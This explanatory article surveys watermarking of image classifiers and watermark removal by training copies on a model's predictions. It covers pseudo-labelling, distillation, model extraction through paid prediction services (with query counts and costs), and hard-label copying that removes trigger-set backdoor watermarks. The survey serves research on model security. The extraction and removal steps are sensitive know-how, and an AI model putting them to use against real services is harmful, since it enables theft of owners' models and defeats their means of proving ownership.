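# Labelling public images with a watermarked model's own predictions: watermark removal and model extraction

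## Watermarked image classifiers and what a thief wants from them

A model watermark is a hidden behaviour that an owner trains into a machine-learning model to recognise stolen copies later. Owners usually watermark an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes, by training it to give secret labels to a small set of chosen pictures, called the trigger set. An independent model would be unlikely to give these labels. If an owner suspects that an online service is running a stolen copy, they send it the trigger pictures and count how many of its labels match the secret ones.

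A thief wants a copy that classifies ordinary images as well as the original does but fails the owner's watermark check. One easy way to get one is to download public images, label them with the watermarked model, and train the copy on those labels. The copy keeps the original's accuracy and often loses the watermark. This closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, and model extraction, in which someone copies a model without permission by training on its answers to queries.

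### From pixels to probabilities

The images in CIFAR-10, a research collection that many watermarking experiments use, measure 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A classifier for them therefore takes in each image as 3,072 numbers and chooses among ten classes (airplane, automobile, cat, ship and so on). A neural network passes the numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines them using adjustable weights, and the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, giving a class with score $z_j$ the probability $\exp z_j / \sum_i \exp z_i$ in the notation of *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019).

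With only three classes, scores of 3 for ship, 1 for airplane and 0 for cat become 20.1, 2.7 and 1 under the exponential, and dividing each by their sum gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The prediction, or hard label, is the class with the highest probability, here "ship". The full list of probabilities is a soft label. It carries more information because it also shows that this ship resembles an airplane more than a cat.

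Training means feeding the network labelled images and adjusting its weights so that it gives the right class a higher probability. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by earlier training.

### Planting the secret answers

Adding a trigger-set watermark takes little beyond ordinary training. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract pictures, assigned each a random class, and trained the network on them along with the normal data, adding two of the pictures to every batch. Large networks have more weights than their task requires, so they can memorise these arbitrary labels as well. Security researchers call this technique a backdoor and normally treat it as an attack.

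The watermark barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked network classified 93.4% of the test images correctly and the watermarked one 93.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, they classified 74.0% and 73.7% correctly. Watermark accuracy, the share of triggers to which a model gives the owner's label, was 100% for both watermarked networks, compared with 7% and 1% for the unmarked ones. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) lists these two properties as requirements for a valid watermark: near-identical behaviour on ordinary images and reliable answers on the triggers.

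Owners differ mainly in where they get their triggers. Four kinds recur in the removal experiments.

- A pattern laid over ordinary images. The owner stamps the word "test" on pictures of ships and labels them all "airplane". Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trace this kind to Zhang and colleagues in 2018.
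- Unrelated images with random labels. This is the scheme of Adi and colleagues, where one of the abstract pictures became an "automobile". Such pictures are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier is for.
- Relabelled training images. The owner leaves a photograph of a dog untouched and labels it "trash can". Namba and Sakuma proposed this because a pirate service can screen incoming pictures for logos or odd content and clean them up before classifying them. An ordinary dog gives such a filter nothing to find.
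- Adversarially perturbed images. The owner changes the pixels of the dog photograph very slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and labels the result "dog".

In the last kind of watermark, unlike the others, the secret answer is the correct one. In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) made triggers by perturbing handwritten digits. Half of the triggers fooled the network (such as a 2 that it read as a 9) and half did not. They then fine-tuned the network until it read all of them correctly. An unmarked model should still misread many of the first half.

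### Counting matches

Suppose the owner has 100 triggers with randomly drawn labels, and the task has 10 classes. An unmarked model hits the owner's label on any one trigger with probability 1/10, so about 10 matches will come up by chance. Eleven or twelve would prove nothing. The count follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of more than 20 matches is

$$P(M>20)=\sum_{j=21}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,100-j}\approx 0.0008,$$

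or about one in 1,200. More than 15 matches, by comparison, would still happen about 4% of the time.

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, use this same test on a lighter-weight alternative to neural networks and checked that it behaves as the formula predicts. With 50 triggers and 10 classes, at least 11 matches should occur by chance 0.935% of the time. They ran 36,000 checks per dataset on models that did not carry the watermark being tested for, and the false alarm rate on handwritten digits was 0.925%.

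A one-in-1,200 chance of a false match is decent evidence against a single suspect, but an owner who scans thousands of online services would probably flag some innocent ones. Using more triggers reduces that risk. *DeepTracer* (2025) considers a case with 2,000 verification images and the same 20% threshold, which an innocent model could reach only by scoring about fifteen standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

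All of this depends on the labels being random. If an unmarked model calls every abstract picture a cat, it still matches only about a tenth of them, because only about a tenth of the labels are "cat". If every trigger had the same label, a model that sees airplanes in noise could match a whole set of noise images labelled "airplane" without any theft. With adversarial triggers, any sufficiently good classifier may give the right labels. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore assumed that an unmarked model had a 50% chance of matching each of their triggers, and put the limit at 42 errors in 100, a watermark accuracy of about 58%.

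In practice, researchers train models without the watermark, count how many triggers those models match by accident, and set the decision threshold above that number. In *REFIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained ten unmarked models and chose thresholds that none of them exceeded. These were 20% for CIFAR-10, 10% for CIFAR-100 and 3% for a reduced version of ImageNet, with 58% for adversarial triggers on all three datasets. Ten models is a small sample for estimating how often a rare false match occurs, though the CIFAR-10 threshold is close to what the formula would give for an error rate of about one in a thousand.

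In *SoK*, a large comparison of watermarks and attacks, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) set thresholds for CIFAR-10 using 30 unmarked models and 100 random trigger sets per scheme, accepting a 5% risk of false accusation. The thresholds were 15% for the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, 49% for images with added noise and 53% for adversarial triggers. The threshold for noise is probably high because of the shared-label problem.

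Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, still complain that the criteria for declaring a watermark present are vague. They estimate a separate threshold for each suspect model from how its answers are distributed over the classes. The criteria have been vague since the early papers. Namba and Sakuma describe the threshold as a number close to 1, and the formal check of Adi and colleagues tolerates only about as large a share of errors on the triggers as the model makes on ordinary images. Neither rule would detect the watermark in a copy that matches 60 of 100 random labels, although no independent model would match that many by luck. Whether an attack counts as having removed a watermark can therefore depend on which rule the experimenter picked.

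A high count also proves nothing if the accuser chose the triggers after seeing the model. Anyone can feed a classifier a hundred strange pictures, write down its answers and present them as a watermark. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels beforehand. The owner can reveal the triggers and labels later but cannot change them.

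### The claim that the watermark is hard to remove

Adi and colleagues claimed that the watermark is hard to remove for someone who does not know the triggers, even if they know how the scheme works. They supported this with a theorem and experiments. The theorem derives an unremovable watermark from a "strong" backdoor, defined as one that nobody can remove with much less effort than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. The derivation is sound, but it does not show that real networks contain such backdoors, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

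The main experiments tested four kinds of fine-tuning. The attacker updated either the last layer or all layers, and either kept the last layer's weights or first replaced them with random ones. The attacker had unrealistically generous resources, with as many training images and as many passes over them as the owner had used. When the owner had embedded the watermark while training the model from scratch, watermark accuracy stayed roughly the same under all four. A watermark added to an already trained model was weaker, and on CIFAR-100 its accuracy dropped dramatically when the attacker randomised the last layer and retrained all layers.

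They also moved watermarked models to a new task. After 20 further rounds of training on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, and with the original last layer restored for the check, the CIFAR-10 model still matched 72% of its triggers and the CIFAR-100 model 62%. A model moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 matched 24%, well above the 0.1% expected by chance with ImageNet's thousand classes. In a last test, the attacker planted a second trigger set on top of the first. Fine-tuning then gradually removed the second watermark, but the original remained.

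This is respectable evidence that the watermark withstands the attacks tested, but it is not conclusive, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that Chen and colleagues later found too small to remove much from a model. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models watermarked with five different trigger-set schemes, including Adi and colleagues', and watermark accuracy fell for all five.

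### Weights or queries

A thief's options depend on their access to the model. A thief with white-box access has the weights and can fine-tune them, delete some of them, or run the model on any number of images for only the cost of electricity. This thief could be a customer who bought the model under a licence and broke its terms, or an insider who stole the file. A thief with black-box access can only send images to a service and read its predictions, so they must train a new model on those predictions.

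A thief with white-box access has the model's weights and can also query the model, so they can do everything that black-box access allows. A thief with only black-box access can get something like white-box access by extracting a good enough copy, although the copy's weights are not the owner's.

Services also differ in what they return. Lukas and colleagues assume that a query returns the full list of probabilities, whereas the extraction attack of Poursiami and colleagues needs only hard labels, meaning the predicted class alone. The owner's check also needs only hard labels, so hiding the probabilities does not protect a pirate service from it.

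Most early trigger-set schemes were designed against customers who break their licence. Among schemes that an owner can check by querying a suspect model, Lederer and colleagues found only two that addressed theft through queries. Later watermarks are meant to carry over into the copied model, which would close this gap.

### Why steal at all

Someone with enough labelled images, computing power and skill can train a classifier without stealing one. Chen and colleagues therefore base their threat model on the premise that a thief with a dataset as good as the owner's has little reason to take the risk. The early removal tests gave the attacker all the owner's ordinary data, so they studied a thief who had little need to steal. Lukas and colleagues also assume that the thief is short of labelled data, and allow at most a third of the data to have correct labels.

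Labels are much scarcer than pictures. Anyone can download millions of photographs, but somebody has to label each one by hand. STL-10 reflects this imbalance, with 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand labelled images will usually classify poorly. The stolen model already classifies well, so the thief wants to keep that ability while removing a hundred memorised exceptions. Lukas and colleagues count an attack as successful if watermark accuracy ends up below the threshold and test accuracy drops by no more than five percentage points.

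The stolen model can also supply the missing labels. A label predicted by a model is called a pseudo-label, and it can be hard or soft. Pseudo-labels take almost no effort to produce, but some are wrong because the model makes mistakes. They may not mean anything for images outside the model's classes. For example, a ten-class classifier given a picture of a violin must still divide its probabilities among classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but use such labels anyway, because even a meaningless prediction is a sample of the original model's behavior.

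## 2013 to 2019: training one model on another model's predictions

Engineers trained models on the predictions of other models for years before anyone did so to remove a watermark. Some were short of labels, some wanted a smaller version of a large model, and some wanted to copy a model that they could only query. The training step is nearly the same in all these cases. An existing model gives an image the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, one per class. The model in training gives it $q_1, q_2, \dots$, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy

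$$H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k,$$

which is smallest when the two lists are equal. With a hard label, one $p_k$ is 1 and the others are 0, so only the new model's probability for that one class counts.

### Networks that label their own training images

In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, using only 100 to 3,000 of the labels. The network trained on labelled and unlabelled digits together. For each unlabelled digit, Lee used the network's most probable class at that point as the true label. The training program recomputed these labels after every weight update, so they improved along with the network.

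The total loss was the average loss on the labelled digits plus $\alpha$ times the average loss on the unlabelled ones. Lee kept $\alpha$ at zero for the first 100 rounds of training, when the network's guesses were still poor, then raised it steadily to 3 by round 600. With 100 labelled digits, the pseudo-labels cut the error rate on test images from 21.9% to 16.2%. With 600, it fell from 8.6% to 5.0%, and with 3,000, from 3.7% to 2.8%.

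A network can learn from its own guesses. Suppose it gives an unlabelled digit a 70% probability of being a 4 and a 30% probability of being a 9. The hard label is then 4, and training on that label pushes the 70% towards 100%. Over thousands of digits, this moves the boundary between 4s and 9s away from regions where many digits lie and towards any gap between the two groups. If there is such a gap, as Lee assumes, a boundary there will misread fewer new digits. With 600 labels, the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled digits, a measure of how uncertain they are, fell from 0.035 to 0.007.

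Soft labels would not have this effect. A training step on the cross-entropy changes the score of class $k$ in proportion to $p_k - q_k$. If a network trains on its own current probabilities, $p = q$, so the network does not change except through any randomness in the training. All of Lee's unlabelled images were digits from the ten classes, so the experiments do not show whether unrelated pictures would help.

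### Distillation and temperature

In knowledge distillation, the labels come from a different network, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a model small enough to serve many users but nearly as accurate as a very large network, or as a group of networks whose predictions they averaged. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a small model can learn from such a group.

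A good teacher is often so confident that its soft labels are almost hard. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 with a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The student could learn from this which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small barely affect the cross-entropy. Their remedy was to divide all the scores by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

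$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more even. For the earlier picture of a ship, the teacher's scores for ship, airplane and cat are 3, 1 and 0, and a half-trained student's scores are 2, 1 and 1.

| | Ship | Airplane | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $T=1$ | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Teacher, $T=2$ | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
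| Student, $T=1$ | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Student, $T=2$ | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

At $T=2$ the student's probability is 13.4 points too high for cat and 4.3 points too high for airplane. Training on the soft label therefore lowers the cat score about three times as much as the airplane score. The hard label "ship" would lower both equally, because it does not distinguish between the wrong answers.

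If the true label $y$ is also available, the student can learn from both. Written as a formula, the distillation loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the true label. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when that weight was small. In the example, the cross-entropy with the teacher at $T=2$ is 0.98 (a perfect match would give 0.91), and the cross-entropy with the true label is 0.55. With $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is $0.9\times4\times0.98+0.1\times0.55$, or about 3.58.

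The factor $T^2$ keeps the two parts of the loss in balance. Dividing the scores by $T$ makes each adjustment $T$ times smaller, and at high temperatures the differences between the two lists of probabilities also shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$. Without the factor, raising the temperature from 2 to 20 would leave the teacher's part with almost no influence. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the teacher's scores directly.

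On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In a speech recognition test, a single network trained to match the averaged predictions of ten networks kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging.

Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its mistakes came from scoring the class "3" too low across all images, and raising that score by a fixed amount brought its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. They chose the amount using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. The soft labels on other digits had evidently carried enough information about what a 3 looks like for the student to recognize one. A student trained only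 on 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test digits, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

A student model can learn a class from images outside that class, provided the teacher's probabilities on those images carry information about it. This matters to someone copying a model without the kind of images it was trained on. However, other handwritten digits resemble a 3 much more than a holiday photograph resembles a chest X-ray. Hinton and colleagues note that the images used for distillation can be entirely unlabelled, but they mostly reused the teacher's training set in their own experiments.

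### Copying a model through its prediction service

In distillation, whoever trains the student normally has the teacher's weights. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied what an outsider can do with only the answers of a paid online service. In the attack they called model extraction, someone who can query a model but does not know its parameters or training data builds another that gives the same or nearly the same answers on the inputs of interest. The attacker may want to avoid paying for queries, learn about private training data, or work out how to evade a spam filter by studying a copy of it.

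Some of their attacks needed no training at all. Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, takes an input $x$ with $d$ numbers and returns the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta,$$

which is a linear equation in the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$. An attacker who queries $d+1$ random inputs gets $d+1$ equations and can solve for every parameter.

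Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, then extracted them. Extracting a digit classifier from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Extracting a decision tree from BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, which at BigML's prices would have cost at most about $20. Both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs. The attacks relied on the precise probabilities that the services returned with each answer. Attacks that used only the predicted class still worked, but for some models they needed up to a hundred times as many queries.

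A deep image classifier has far too many weights for this kind of algebra to be practical. Other attackers had trained substitute networks on a classifier's answers, but mainly to find adversarial images that would fool the original. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against extraction, these substitutes are much less accurate than copies meant to be used as classifiers, because the attacker only wants to know where the boundaries between classes lie.

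### Copycat CNN: three million photographs and hard labels

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tried to copy deep image classifiers using ordinary photographs. They collected 3,297,259 images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and 123,403 from Microsoft's COCO collection, and discarded any existing labels. They then sent all 3.4 million images to the original classifier, recorded only the predicted class for each, and trained a copy on the results.

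They copied three classifiers of their own, for facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite pictures. The copies reached between 94% and 99% of the originals' accuracy. For comparison, they also trained networks on a smaller set of images from the original classifier's task, with correct, human-made labels. These networks did worse than the copies on all three tasks. On everyday objects, the network trained on human-made labels reached 82.1% and the copy reached 94.0%.

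The larger number of photographs explains part of that gap, but the labels helped too. When Correia-Silva and colleagues kept the smaller set of object images and replaced its correct labels with the original model's predictions, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 90.0%. They suggest that reproducing the original's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more to a copier than having correct labels. The test images came from CIFAR-10, on which the original had trained, while the smaller set came from STL-10. The original's predictions would therefore also have carried some information about how CIFAR-10 divides its classes.

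The object result is less surprising than the term "non-problem domain" suggests, because ImageNet contains many dogs, ships and airplanes. The crossings are a better test, since few of these photographs show a street from above. The copy scored 95.0% on that task against the original's 95.8%, but the task has only two classes. All the copies also started from weights already trained on faces or on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn visual features from the stolen labels alone. The comparison networks were pretrained in the same way.

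Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API. Labelling all 3.4 million pictures cost \$342 and took just under four days. The service required the face's location, so they marked each whole picture as a face. The copy scored 34.1% on the test faces and the service itself 35.1%. These figures are hard to interpret, because two models that are each right about a third of the time may be right on different faces.

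### Knockoff Nets: 60,000 photographs and full probabilities

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) needed far fewer queries in *Knockoff Nets*. They copied four image classifiers: one for 256 kinds of object, one for 200 bird species, one for 67 kinds of indoor scene and one for five grades of diabetic eye disease. They sent each classifier 60,000 random images and received the full list of probabilities for every image. The images came from either the 1.2 million in the best-known part of ImageNet or 550,000 in OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr.

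| Original | Classes | Queries and answers | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copycat CNN*: facial expressions | 7 | 3.4 million, class only | 88.7% | 83.0% |
| *Copycat CNN*: everyday objects | 9 | 3.4 million, class only | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| *Copycat CNN*: satellite crossings | 2 | 3.4 million, class only | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| *Copycat CNN*: Microsoft Emotion API | 7 | 3.4 million, class only | 35.1% | 34.1% |
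| *Knockoff Nets*: objects | 256 | 60,000, probabilities | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| *Knockoff Nets*: birds | 200 | 60,000, probabilities | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| *Knockoff Nets*: indoor scenes | 67 | 60,000, probabilities | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| *Knockoff Nets*: diabetic eye disease | 5 | 60,000, probabilities | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The *Knockoff Nets* rows give the results for ImageNet pictures. OpenImages gave similar results, a little worse on three tasks and better on indoor scenes (69.9%). Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and varied set of images will work. The bird result is the most striking, because the copy named the right species 68% of the time even though only about 1% of the species appear among the ImageNet classes.

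Relevant images still help. ImageNet shares 42% of its classes with the 256-object task, and that copy came closest to its original. It shares no classes with the eye disease task, where the copy lost more than ten points. In a variant of the experiment, a learning algorithm chose which kinds of picture to send next, favouring kinds that the original had classified confidently. When the pool included the original's own training images, the bird copy needed 10,000 queries instead of 60,000 to reach 68%. The gain was small when the pool held only outside images.

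The form of the answer mattered more. On the 256-object task, copies that received only the predicted class reached 76% to 84% of the original's accuracy. The top two probabilities brought this to 91% and the top five to 96%. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places cost the copier almost nothing. Hard labels did much better in *Copycat CNN*, probably because Correia-Silva and colleagues collected 57 times as many of them for tasks with at most nine classes. (Chen and colleagues later compared soft and hard labels for watermark removal.)

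Orekondy and colleagues present their method as related to distillation, except that the copier has neither the true labels nor the teacher's scores. The copier therefore drops the second part of the distillation loss ($\lambda=0$) and trains at a temperature of 1. Lacking the scores matters little in principle, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the scores up to a constant, which does not affect the softmax. Anyone who receives precise probabilities can therefore recompute them at any temperature, although rounding would make the results inaccurate for the smallest ones.

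They also copied a commercial service that describes faces, by sending it photographs of celebrities and faces cropped from OpenImages. The queries cost about \$30, and the copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. The test labels came from the service itself, after manual screening, so this result measures agreement with the service more than accuracy.

As in *Copycat CNN*, the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet, and so did the originals. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack, lists a publicly available pretrained network among its assumptions, along with a service that returns the probability of every class. Copiers can usually download such a network, but the service's operator decides whether to return all the probabilities.

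### The same training step under different conditions

Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of copying in which the copier knows the original network, its task and its data. Distillation and copying differ in who trains the new model, what they use to train it, and whose permission they have.

| | Pseudo-labelling | Knowledge distillation | Model extraction | Watermark removal |
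|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the labelling model's weights | The person training it | The person training the student | Only the owner | The owner, and often the thief |
| Starting weights of the new model | The network's own current weights | Usually random | Random, or from a public pretrained network | The watermarked model's weights (fine-tuning), or as in extraction |
| Source of images | Unlabelled images of the same task | Usually the teacher's training set; unlabelled images also work | Public images, images of the task, or generated ones | Public images, sometimes with a few labelled images of the task |
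| Form of label | Hard | Soft, often with true labels added | Soft or hard, depending on the service | Soft or hard if the thief has the weights |
| Aim | Higher accuracy from few labels | A smaller or faster model | A working copy without the owner's costs | A working copy that fails the watermark check |
| Does the owner consent? | Yes, it is their own model | Normally yes | No | No |

Someone can have access to a model without the owner's consent to distil it. Lederer and colleagues consider two kinds of thief, one of which is a customer who breaks a licence. That customer has everything an engineer needs for distillation and might run the same program.

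For a watermark, the starting weights probably matter most. A copy that starts from the watermarked model's weights already gives the secret answers, so training has to remove them. A copy that starts from random or public weights can learn them only if the labels on other pictures carry information about them. Experiments in 2019 tested whether those labels do.

### What agreement guarantees about accuracy

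A copier who lacks labelled images cannot measure a copy's accuracy directly, but can count how often the copy and the original give the same label. Suppose the original gets 93 of 100 test images right and the copy agrees with it on 97. In the worst case, all three disagreements are on images the original got right. The copy then gets those three wrong and the other 90 right, so its accuracy is at least 90%.

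In general, let $f(x)$ be the original's label for an image, $g(x)$ the copy's and $y$ the true one. The copy is certainly right wherever the original is right and the two agree, so

$$P(g=y)\;\ge\;P(f=y \text{ and } g=f)\;=\;P(f=y)-P(f=y \text{ and } g\neq f)\;\ge\;P(f=y)-P(g\neq f).$$

The copy's accuracy is therefore at least the original's accuracy minus the rate of disagreement, and at most the original's accuracy plus that rate. The upper limit is 96% in the example, which the copy would reach if it were right and the original wrong on all three images.

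The reverse inference, from equal accuracy to high agreement, is much weaker. Two models that are each 93% accurate may make entirely different mistakes and agree on only 86% of images. Two models that are each 35% accurate, like the Emotion API, may not agree on any image. A copy can therefore have low fidelity, meaning that it often gives different labels from the original, and still match the original's accuracy, which is enough for a thief who only wants a working classifier.

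The bound holds only if both quantities are measured on the same kind of images, and those must be images of the task. Suppose a ten-class photo classifier labels nearly all random noise "airplane". A program that always answers "airplane" would agree with it on nearly all noise but get only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. For the same reason, high agreement on the public pictures used to train the copy is a poor guide to the copy's accuracy on the task. Tramèr and colleagues reported two error rates, one over test data and one over inputs drawn uniformly from all possible values. The uniform rate makes sense for a table with a few columns but not for images, because nearly every combination of pixel values looks like noise.

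Measuring agreement doesn't require true labels, so a thief needs only some unlabelled photographs of the right kind and the owner's advertised accuracy. The result will be approximate because the owner measured that accuracy on other images.

A copy can agree with a watermarked model on nearly all ordinary images and still give the trigger images almost any labels. If it agreed on all 10,000 ordinary test images and on none of 100 triggers, its overall agreement would still be 99%.

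### Extraction in 2026

Researchers now treat copying a model through queries as a standing risk of offering a prediction service. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines model extraction much as Tramèr and colleagues did. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which the customer's computer encrypts the data and the server computes on it without decrypting it. The customer never sees the private part of the model, but does receive class probabilities and can train a copy on them. Wei and colleagues aim only to avoid making extraction easier, not to eliminate the risk.

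*Knockoff Nets* remains a common test attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it from a standard software toolbox, alongside a simpler attack that trains a copy on the probabilities returned for an auxiliary dataset. The queries come from the original model's own dataset, which is split into 60% for training the original, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. This gives the attacker better images than public photographs would, so success here does not show that the attack would work with unrelated images.

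Attackers can also train a second network to generate the queries instead of using photographs. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) finds that two such attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands. Orekondy and colleagues found that image services charged \$1 to \$2 per thousand queries. At that price, labelling 60,000 public photographs would cost \$60 to \$120, and labelling each million generated images would cost \$1,000 to \$2,000.

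## 2019: copying a watermarked model from its labels alone

*Knockoff Nets* showed that a classifier's answers are enough to copy most of its accuracy. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the copy also inherits the watermark. They trained copies on a watermarked model's hard labels, without using the triggers. In six of seven tests, the copies matched no more triggers than random guessing would. In the seventh, a weak trace of the watermark remained. They also found a faster attack for a thief who has the model's weights.

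### Why ordinary queries should miss the triggers

Both attacks rely on Shafieinejad and colleagues' hypothesis that a watermarked network handles two separate groups of inputs: ordinary images, which it classifies correctly, and triggers, which it has been trained to misclassify. The triggers don't fit the pattern of the ordinary images, so the network has to memorise them. A thief who sends only ordinary images never gets an answer that depends on what was memorised, so a new network trained on the answers can't learn it.

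Suppose an owner trains two networks, one with a watermark and one without, and both give the same hard label to each of a thief's 25,000 images. The thief then gets the same training set from either network, so a copy of the watermarked one will match no more triggers, on average, than a copy of the clean one. If the two networks disagree on 500 images, only those 500 labels can carry information about the watermark. Shafieinejad and colleagues similarly argue that an original that is never wrong would return the true labels, and that a copy trained on those can't inherit a watermark.

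Soft labels can carry more, because two networks can agree that a picture shows a ship and still give that class different probabilities. (Experiments in 2026 examined which hidden behaviours reach a student this way.)

The hypothesis fits some watermarks better than others. Abstract pictures are clearly outliers among photographs of cats and ships, but a photograph of a ship with a logo added still looks mostly like other photographs of ships, and a relabelled photograph of a dog looks like any other photograph of a dog. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested logos, a fixed pattern of noise laid over images, and abstract pictures, but not relabelled photographs or adversarial triggers.

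Their result therefore may not hold for every watermark. Lukas and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later tested eleven schemes. None withstood every attack, but no single attack from the literature removed every watermark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that trigger-set watermarks fail to prove ownership, and that researchers had overlooked this partly because they tested against an incomplete set of attacks.

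### Training a copy on hard labels

In the black-box attack, the thief sends unlabelled images to the watermarked model and records the predicted class for each. The thief then trains a new network from scratch on the images and these labels until its accuracy levels off. Unlike the copiers in *Knockoff Nets*, this thief uses images of the same kind as the owner's and never sees the model's probabilities, so hiding them would not stop the attack.

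Shafieinejad and colleagues gave the copy the same architecture as the original because a smaller network would lose accuracy and a larger one would need more queries. They also thought that a similar network would be more likely to pick up the watermark, which makes a matching architecture the hardest case for the attacker.

They used LeNet for MNIST, VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100. With the logo and noise watermarks, every marked image has the same secret label, and they checked for the watermark using marked images that the original model had not trained on. With the abstract pictures, the labels vary, and they used the same pictures for training and checking. The table gives the accuracy loss and watermark accuracy of the black-box copy, and its last three columns give running times in minutes.

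| Dataset and watermark | Accuracy lost (points) | Watermark accuracy | Training the original | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 0.3 | 9.6% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.2 | 8.5% | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, abstract | 0.2 | 8.6% | 2.6 | 5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 3.7 | 8.1% | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 2.4 | 3.4% | 178 | 208 | 20 |
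| CIFAR-10, abstract | 3.0 | 20% | 112 | 158 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, abstract | 1.2 | 1% | 203 | 177 | 10 |

Shafieinejad and colleagues define full removal as a watermark accuracy no better than random guessing, which means about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. On CIFAR-10, the copy's watermark accuracy on the abstract pictures is 20%, about twice the level of random guessing. With 100 triggers, the number that Adi and colleagues used, an unrelated model would match 20 or more only about once in 500 tries. The copy's accuracy equals the 20% threshold that Chen and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 and exceeds the 15% that Lukas and colleagues found for abstract pictures, so an owner using the 15% threshold would have detected the copy.

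For logos and noise, 10% is a rough benchmark, because all the marked images have the same secret label. A copy that ignores the mark and classifies the underlying picture matches that label only when the picture belongs to that class or the copy mistakes it for that class. The 3.4% for noise therefore doesn't mean that the attack removed this watermark more thoroughly than the others.

The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 are within the five points that Lukas and colleagues allow for a successful attack. But Shafieinejad and colleagues call these losses "negligible", which is generous, since a loss of 3.7 points means about 370 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

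### What the thief saves

The black-box attack saved the work of labelling. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which data scientists reported spending about 80% of their time preparing and managing data. The attack did not save computing time on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 it took 17% to 47% longer than training the original model.

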